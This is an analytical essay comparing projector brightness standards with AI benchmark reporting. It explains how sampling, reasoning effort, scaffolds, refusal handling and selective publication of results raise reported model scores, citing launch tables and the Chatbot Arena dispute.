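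Both IEC introductions also state that the test signals correspond closely to typical uses with computer text and graphics. Both standards explicitly exclude ordinary television signals from their scope. The objection that ANSI lumens understate a CRT projector's performance with films therefore concerns a use that these standards did not claim to cover. Home-theatre buyers relied on the figure anyway, probably because no equally common figure existed for video.

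A common figure helped people compare different technologies. Display Daily reports that in 1998 Barco sold a projector called the Light Cannon, rated at 2,600 ANSI lumens, and a new CRT projector rated at 410. If the CRT model had a peak rating about five times its ANSI rating, as many did, its peak rating would have been around 2,000 lumens. A buyer comparing that with the Light Cannon's 2,600 would have thought the two projectors fairly similar in brightness.

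### The later standards

ANSI later split the subject between two standards. *Audiovisual Systems* (1997), numbered IT7.228, covers projectors with a fixed number of pixels. The committee made substantial changes to its text and had to put it through a second public review. *Audiovisual Systems* (1998), numbered IT7.227, directly revises the 1992 standard and covers CRT and laser projectors.

The IEC 61947 standards of 2001 and 2002 kept this division. According to Display Daily, the 2002 standard was "basically the same" as the ANSI method, and ANSI retired its two standards on 25 July 2003.

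The term "ANSI lumens" stayed in use after the standards were retired. In about 2008, SVC Online still called ANSI lumens the de facto industry standard. *Beyond the Marketing*, an article on the product-testing site RTINGS, still defines the unit by the 1997 standard and describes the same nine readings. "ANSI lumens" on a recent box therefore refers to a retired standard, though the method has hardly changed.

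ISO/IEC 21118, *Information technology* (2020), sets the current rules for specification sheets and refers to the IEC standard of 2002. It defines the published light output as an average across production, with a tolerance for individual projectors, and applies the same rule to the ratio between the centre and corner zones. The 2020 edition added a description of colour quality and has been under periodic review since January 2025.

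## How test conditions raise an AI score

The ANSI procedure fixes the test picture, the contrast check and the positions of the readings, which leaves a projector manufacturer few ways to raise the lumen figure. AI developers choose most of the corresponding conditions themselves, including how many times a model may try each question, how long it may reason and which tools it has. Any of these can change a score by more than the gap between rival models.

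### More attempts

To measure pass@k, a tester could simply make k attempts and look for at least one success, but the result would vary a good deal from one run to the next, as *PythonSaga* (2024) points out. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a steadier estimate. The tester makes a larger number of attempts, n, counts the correct ones, c, and calculates the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n would include at least one success:

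pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

If a model tries a question five times and succeeds twice, there are ten ways to pick two of the five attempts, and three of those pairs contain only failures. Pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is therefore 70%. Treating the 40% success rate as exact and calculating 1 − 0.6² gives 64%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@2, because an unlucky set of attempts raises the estimated chance of repeated failure by more than an equally lucky set lowers it.

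The number of attempts allowed, k, affects a score far more than the choice of formula does. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Codex-12B, an early OpenAI model, solved 28.8% of them on one attempt, 46.8% within ten and 72.3% within a hundred. Changing k can also reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 led Meta's Code Llama Python 13B by 47.0% to 43.3% on one attempt, but Code Llama led by 77.4% to 74.9% with ten. These figures come from different teams, so other conditions may also have differed.

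In the following made-up example, only the scoring rule changes. A model takes a test of 100 questions. On any attempt it has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 questions and a 30% chance of solving each of another 30, and it can never solve the last 20. The table gives the expected number of questions credited under several rules.

| Scoring rule | From the 50 easier questions | From the 30 harder ones | Score |
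|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30 | 9 | 39% |
| pass@4 | 48.7 | 22.8 | 71.5% |
| pass@64 | 50 | 30 | 80% |
| Majority of 64, wrong answers scattered | 50 | 30 | 80% |
| Majority of 64, wrong answers to the harder questions agree | 50 | 0 | 50% |

The model is the same in every row, but its score ranges from 39% to 80%. Given enough attempts, it can answer every question except the 20 impossible ones.

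Real benchmarks also contain questions that a model keeps failing on repeated attempts. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so it must have kept failing many of the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, which left very few tasks unsolved.

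### Votes and selections

A majority vote helps when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, even if the model is usually wrong. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, 64 attempts will produce about 19 correct answers. The right answer wins easily if the other 45 are scattered over many different mistakes, but loses if they are all the same mistake.

Voting can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. When the wrong answers agree, the model gets none of the 30 harder questions right by voting, compared with nine by single attempts. The total still rises from 39% to 50% because voting improves results on the easier questions. If all the wrong answers to each easier question were also identical, the mistake would occasionally win a majority by chance, even with 64 samples, and the model would get about 47 of the 50 right.

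A developer can also have a program or a second model pick the best of several answers. If it always picked a right answer when there was one, the score would equal pass@k. Picking at random would score no better than a single attempt. In the example, four attempts include a right answer for 71.5 of the 100 questions, so a picker that found it nine times in ten would score about 64%.

### Longer reasoning

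More reasoning lets a model check its work, try another approach or finish a calculation instead of guessing the result. The gain differs greatly between models. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model's score on FrontierCode Diamond, a hard programming test, rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed at 5–6% at every setting. The lead of Anthropic's model therefore grew from about two to one at low effort to more than five to one at the maximum.

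A model's highest setting does not always produce its highest score. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored lower on FrontierCode 2.0 at its "Max" setting, which cost an average of $44.70 a task, than at the cheaper "Xhigh" setting.

### Memory, tools and instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the benchmark's official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped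 the oldest part.

OpenAI replaced this with a scaffold that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Neither change gave the model any information about the games, but on the public games its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on a set of games it does not publish. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the score and total cost for every effort setting. Costs in the table are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

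| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, with OpenAI's memory features | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
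| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The effect of one condition depends on another. Reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points in the standard scaffold and by about three in the other, probably because a model that remembers its earlier conclusions doesn't have to reach them again. Surprisingly, more effort per move made the whole test cheaper at most settings.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the role of the harness, or scaffold. The scaffold accounts for the last 37 points, but GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was itself a record. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same two memory features, reached only 38.3% on the public games.

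Tools can add abilities that a model lacks, such as looking up a fact or running a program. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third scaffold that let it run its own code, and the model wrote maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no similar tools. Tools can also shrink the differences between models. Vellum, a company that makes software for AI developers, reports that three Claude models scored within 1.4 points of each other on one test with tools, but that Fable 5.1 led the other two by three points without them.

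Prompts can raise a score in less obvious ways. Worked examples show a model what form the answer should take, so fewer correct answers are marked wrong because of their format, and a request to reason step by step makes the model use more computation. Instructions can also steer it towards whatever the graders reward. On FrontierCode, which tests whether a change to a program is good enough for its maintainers to accept, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated clean-up, and said that the goal was "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says that it did not optimise these instructions for the test and that they resemble those in Codex, its programming product. Even with these instructions, GPT-6 Astra finished just behind Claude Fable 5 on both versions of FrontierCode that OpenAI listed.

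Test limits can lower a score, which helps a developer when the score belongs to a model it wants to beat. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI lists 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a 300-turn limit caused the older model's low score, and that the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The new model's score is about seven times the older model's score in the table, but only about 3.4 times the one in the footnote.

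A newer condition is how testers handle refusals. Claude Fable 5 declines some questions for safety reasons, and testers can count these as failures or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53% with Opus 4.8 answering those. If Opus 4.8 got about half of them right, its answers contributed four or five percentage points to the score.

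### Cases from 2023 to 2025

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, but the two models had been tested under different conditions. Google sampled 32 answers to each question from Gemini Ultra and used the most common one if enough of the samples agreed, or otherwise the single answer the model rated most likely. GPT-4 gave one answer to each question after five worked examples. Google's technical report also gave each model's score under the other's conditions. GPT-4 scored 87.3% with the 32-sample method, still behind Gemini Ultra, but Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with one answer after five examples, which put it behind GPT-4.

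OpenAI's o3 scored higher when it used more computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of the model on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles. The preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. But OpenAI had changed the model, so the drop cannot be attributed to computation alone.

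In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored above 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, with what it described as aggressive use of test-time compute. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, measured about 10% for the released model. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's score might have been higher because it used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems.

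In February 2025, xAI reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. This score came from a majority vote over 64 samples. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored 77.3%, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which xAI charted without a vote, scored 86.5%. As with Gemini Ultra, the extra samples changed which model came first.

Anthropic's launch of Claude 4 in May 2025 was easier to follow because the table showed scores with and without parallel attempts. Claude Opus 4 solved 72.5% of SWE-bench Verified without them and 79.4% with them, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7% and 80.2%. For the higher figures, Anthropic generated several solutions, discarded those that broke existing tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

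By then Google was also stating its test conditions more plainly. Its model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, specifies one attempt per question, with no majority voting or parallel computation unless indicated.

### What current launch tables disclose

Launch tables in 2026 mostly report single attempts, and the main differences now lie in effort, scaffolds and the treatment of rivals.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to approved organisations for security and biomedical work. By Franzen's count, one or the other leads on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's comparison. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable scored 49.1% at Xhigh effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at Medium effort. Some of Fable's eight-point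 lead over Carbon could come from the effort setting, given how much higher effort helped Fable 5 on FrontierCode Diamond. Anthropic may not have been able to run Carbon at a higher setting, because Google had given only selected users access to it. According to Franzen, the system card also warns that laboratories used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, a security test.

According to Digital Applied, Anthropic averaged five trials at maximum effort for the earlier Fable 5 and copied competitors' figures from their own cards without re-running the tests. Reusing competitors' figures is common practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* also uses rivals' self-reported numbers by default, with those for the highest reasoning setting where available. Google's own scores are for single attempts, averaged over several trials on the smaller benchmarks. Google DeepMind's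 model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, with results from August 2026, refers readers to a separate page for the methods.

Copied figures can be fair, and AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, allows a rough check. OpenAI lists 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1 gives the same model 19.6%, as Vellum reports. For Claude Fable 5, OpenAI lists 17.4% and Anthropic 17.1%. Each company gave its rival a slightly higher score than the rival gave itself, and neither difference matters much next to Fable 5.1's score of 31.4%.

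OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra treats rivals in several ways, depending on the row:

- On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself under the intended procedure.
- On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the benchmark's authors ran the Claude models with the official settings.
- On BenchCAD, a test of engineering design, the Claude scores include three changes that Anthropic made to the test. OpenAI does not state whether GPT-6 Astra's score includes them.
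- On ExploitGym, a hacking test, the scores under the name Fable come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

The ARC-AGI-3 row makes the most uneven comparison. It lists 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra ran in a scaffold with memory features and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the official one. According to a footnote, OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-6 Astra. When both models use the official scaffold, GPT-6 Astra's lead falls from 92 points to 55, which is still a very large improvement.

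OpenAI notes below the table that every score is "the maximum at any effort". Taking the maximum by itself raises scores slightly, because results vary by chance. If six settings were equally good and each result had a chance error of about two points, the best of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average. On ARC-AGI-3, the 99.9% came from High effort, while Max gave 98.6%.

A careful reader can find most of this in the footnotes, but a news summary usually reproduces only the table. Some include more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. It also includes OpenAI's note that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Whether the omission raised or lowered Fable's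 score depends on how hard those tasks were.

### When buyers can get the higher score

Developers can fairly answer the charge that such figures are inflated by pointing out that customers can use the same conditions. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, and that ChatGPT and Codex both work this way. This defence succeeds on ARC-AGI-3, where the higher score comes from features that customers already have and costs less to obtain than the lower one. ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold to compare all companies' models through one interface, but a buyer who wants to know how GPT-6 Astra will perform in Codex learns more from the 99.9%.

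The defence also holds, with a qualification, when the extra computation is expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. At the max setting, an average task costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes. Anyone can pay for this setting, and it is cheap for a hard problem that would otherwise take an engineer a week.

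Few buyers can afford the most expensive setting for every task, though, much as a CRT projector's limited beam current cannot light the whole screen as brightly as a small patch. With $1,000 to spend on tasks like those in FrontierCode 2.0, a buyer could run Fable 5.2 on about 149 of them at High effort, where Franzen gives an average of $6.72 per task, but on only 22 at Max. A score from Max therefore describes only the few tasks run at that setting. The rest will run at lower settings, and LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) judges the model less efficient at medium and low effort. The comparison is limited because a rich enough buyer could run every task at Max, while no amount of money would make the projector's whole screen as bright as the patch.

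When nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, pass@k overstates what a user will get from a model, much as a reading from the bright patch overstates a projector's total light. The model in the 100-question example scores 80% on pass@64, but a user who asks once and trusts the answer will be right 39% of the time. Pass@k is more useful when answers are easy to check. A programmer with a thorough set of tests, or a mathematician with a proof checker, can run 64 attempts and keep one that passes, at up to 64 times the cost of a single attempt.

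Buyers also can't reproduce a score that depends on something the developer doesn't sell, such as Anthropic's internal scoring model for Claude 4 or a model without its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran it without production safeguards. The version on sale at launch refuses to write such attacks, even as a demonstration. The score is useful for judging how dangerous the model could be, but ordinary customers can't get that performance from the version they buy.

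Some developers now report the cost beside the score, which shows the trade-off between them much more clearly than a price list does. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but at Max effort it averaged $12.82 a task on FrontierCode 2.0, nearly double what Fable cost at High effort for almost the same score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. Newsroom America reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

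## How choosing what to publish raises an AI score

A developer can fix every test condition in advance and still raise its reported scores afterwards by choosing which results to publish. It may have scores from several runs, several versions of the model and dozens of benchmarks, and nobody expects it to publish them all.

### The best of several runs

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 70% on some benchmark. Chance pushes each measured score up or down, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, how far above 70% will it be?

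With two versions, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the higher score is about 0.56σ too high on average. Statisticians have tabulated the values for larger numbers of versions.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score | With a spread of 2 points |
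|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 5.0 points |

The best of the ten scores about 73%, although no version's true accuracy is above 70%. Testing another ninety versions would add only 1.9 points, so a developer gets most of the gain from the first ten. The winning version would average 70% if retested, so this kind of inflation is easy to expose.

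Only the spread between runs on the same questions matters here. If the question set happens to suit the model, all ten versions benefit equally, so picking the best of them does not increase that advantage.

In practice, some versions are better than others. If true ability also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured scores have a spread of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and the best of ten lies about 4.4 points above the average. About half of that lead comes from ability and half from luck. Picking the top scorer is therefore a sensible way to choose a model, but its score tends to overstate its ability. The developer can correct this by retesting the chosen version and publishing the new score. The production average in ISO/IEC 21118 likewise stops a projector manufacturer from advertising the brightness of its best unit.

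### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about choosing which scores to publish concerns Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points about 51%.

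In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions at the same time and publish the score of only one. They identified 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Reka, a small company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Counting a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43.

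How much this raised anyone's score is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the body of the paper. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, because testing more versions never lowers the expected maximum. By the table above, the first figure implies a spread between versions of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

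LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the chance error in a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

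Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference in quality. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained four places without having a better model.

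The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Given the margins of error, the gap is just large enough to suggest that voters really preferred the higher-scoring version.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a gain like that should count. LMArena treats only luck as bias, and argues that helping developers find their best model is good. If the developer releases the version that won, users get the model that voters preferred. But a company that enters 27 versions can use the site's voters to choose among them, which gives it an advantage over a company that enters one. Singh and colleagues showed in another simulation that a weaker family of models could then rank above a stronger one.

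LMArena denied that it had favoured anyone. It wrote that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere, the company where several of the researchers worked, to test nine unreleased models in 2025. The counts of private versions show that developers used the option very unequally, but not who had permission to use it. Cohere also competes on the leaderboard, and the study began after its staff noticed that one of their models was appearing in unusually few contests.

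Besides private testing, Singh and colleagues criticised unequal access to contest data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, which gave those companies many more examples of what visitors ask and prefer. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues also counted 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing without announcing it, compared with 47 that it officially listed as retired.

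LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and gave 40.9% instead, but the difference is mostly a matter of labels. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and the paper counts models whose weights anyone can download separately, at 29.7%. The two categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. LMArena made a milder promise to mark the winning version's score as "provisional" if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the luck because they are cast after the version is chosen. But a developer with exactly ten versions would avoid the label. If those versions were equally good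 and the winner's score rested on 2,000 votes, that score would start about 12 points too high. This is a small difference in quality, but it could move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. The score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

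LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the ranked version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, which suggested that Meta had tuned it to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that LMArena was changing its own policies as a result. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

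Luck among Meta's 27 private versions can't explain much of that fall. If all 27 had been equally good, with 2,000 votes each, the best would have scored about 16 points too high. In the Aya-Vision-32B experiment, a 38-point gap contained only nine other models. The tuning probably accounts for most of the thirty places, so users who downloaded Maverick did not get the model that had reached that rank.

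Meta partly disclosed the substitution by including the word "experimental" in the announcement. But it used the score to promote Maverick, and a reader could easily take it for the score of the released model. Yann LeCun later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which suggests that the problem went beyond this one leaderboard.

### Leaving out questions

Removing questions from a benchmark can also raise a score, but the largest possible increase is easy to calculate. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it said it had left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because their solutions could not run on its infrastructure.

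GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the remaining 477 problems, or about 260. Counting the missing 23 as failures gives 52.1%, which OpenAI also published, and counting them as successes gives 56.7%. If the model had solved a third of the missing problems, its score on the full set would have been 53.6%, one percentage point below its score on the 477.

The published score could fall by at most 23/500, or 4.6%, of its value. A score of 75% could fall to 71.6% at worst, and no score could fall by more than 4.6 percentage points. Even a drop this small can exceed a model's lead over its nearest rival.

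Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes leaving out some of the benchmark's problems as fairly common. Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but later fixed the other 11 and used all 500. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16, some because their tests need network access. These differing totals indicate that the missing problems can be run with enough work, so OpenAI's reason for leaving some out has more to do with its own computers than with the benchmark. Still, OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. If it had been removing the problems each new model failed, the number would probably have changed each time.

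### Which benchmarks and which rivals

A developer can raise its apparent performance much more by choosing which benchmarks to publish. Suppose two companies' models are equally good overall but have different strengths, so their scores on 20 benchmarks typically differ by 3 points in one direction or the other. If the first company publishes only the ten benchmarks that suit its model best, it will win about nine of them, with an average lead of about 2.3 points across the ten. If the second company does the same with the same 20 results, both will appear to be ahead. Repeating the tests would confirm both tables, because the differences are real. A reader could spot the problem only by seeing the ten results that each table leaves out.

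Real launch announcements overlap even less than these two would. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in a single release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the tenth most common in 24.5%.

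Some of this variety has harmless causes. The collection includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out only in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the longer technical documents where a developer may report more results. Their count shows that buyers can compare few models from announcements alone, but it can't show that developers chose benchmarks to hide weaknesses.

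Developers also choose how to describe a test. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Baack and colleagues found that other announcements listed it under "Reasoning" or, in one case, "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers sometimes leave a whole kind of ability out of their published results. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked the main tables of 2026 releases from four developers for seven benchmarks that test whether a model can use information wherever it appears in a very long text. The tables contained none of the 28 possible results. For seven benchmarks of coding and other agent work, they contained 20 out of 28. A shared gap like this is poor evidence that any one company is hiding a bad result, since none of them would lose by comparison with the others. But whatever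 the reason for the gap, the tables don't help a buyer who works with long documents.

Leaving out some rivals can make a model look better even when every benchmark is reported. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an early version of Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in Meta's family, beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several tests but fell behind OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A table with only the first three rivals would make Behemoth look like the leader. Such a table is defensible because the other three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Behemoth was not, but a customer who wants the best answers has no reason to exclude them.

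### Tests that developers write themselves

Baack and colleagues found 36 cases in which a developer reported its own model's results on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created. OpenAI had written ten such benchmarks. More than half of the 36 came out in 2025, so the practice seems to be growing.

Amazon's launch of Ergo on 1 December 2026 is a recent example. Customers can download the model's weights, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes it as promising faster and cheaper coding. Amazon (2026) tested it on nine public benchmarks and on three parts of its own FMR-Bench, which uses tasks from Amazon's businesses. The strongest competitor with downloadable weights was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model.

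| Test | Whose test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon | 20.5 | 13.1 |
| Code Quality | Amazon | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Public | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| DeepSWE | Public | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| ProgramBench | Public | 23.5 | 24.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Public | 21.3 | 35.7 |

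Ergo beat every other open-weight model on all three of Amazon's tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Kimi came first on the other eight, including four that the table leaves out.

Amazon argues that its own tests are the most objective because it keeps their data out of training. This is reasonable, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Ergo also doesn't come first overall on Amazon's tests; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 on AI SWE, 20 points higher. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, and a company can keep the exact questions out of training and still train its model on similar work. Amazon knows what its engineers need and presumably built Ergo with that in mind, while Kimi's developers had never seen the test. The results may therefore be a good guide only for businesses that resemble Amazon.

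To its credit, Amazon included unfavourable results in its table, such as Ergo's sixth place among the eight open-weight models on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. It also marked which results came from independent leaderboards and which from its own runs. Amazon was selective mostly in its wording and charts. The text emphasises Ergo's first place on all seven coding tests among *American* open-weight models, a group that excludes Kimi, and the chart of speed and cost compares Ergo only with Kimi.

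A developer can influence a benchmark without writing it. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the arrangement secret until the o3 announcement, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't prove that o3's score was wrong, but readers could have treated the score with more caution if they had known about the funding.

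### Ordinary reasons for dropping a benchmark

Developers often have good reasons to stop reporting a test. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found that some tests rejected correct repairs. It also cited contamination, the presence of test material in training data. By September, Vals AI had archived the benchmark because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

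Vals AI's final results are also relevant to OpenAI's motives for no longer reporting the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, and OpenAI's later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 96.2%, a difference of four problems, so OpenAI had little to hide by then. The results are weaker evidence about its motives in February, when its models were different.

Independent results on the benchmarks a developer left out are the most useful evidence of whether the omission made its model look better. If the model does about as well on them as on the published ones, it did not. A developer whose model ranks near the top on the published benchmarks but much lower on the others should explain the omission. The comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* pooled the leading laboratories, so it can't show whether any single company benefited from its choice of benchmarks.

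It also helps to check whether a developer is consistent in its reasons for dropping benchmarks. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in that year's announcements came after the report. Many developers were evidently willing to advertise scores on a faulty test. If one of them later dropped a different benchmark, citing its faults, just after falling behind on it, the explanation would deserve some suspicion. OpenAI did apply its reasoning more widely. It later examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken too.

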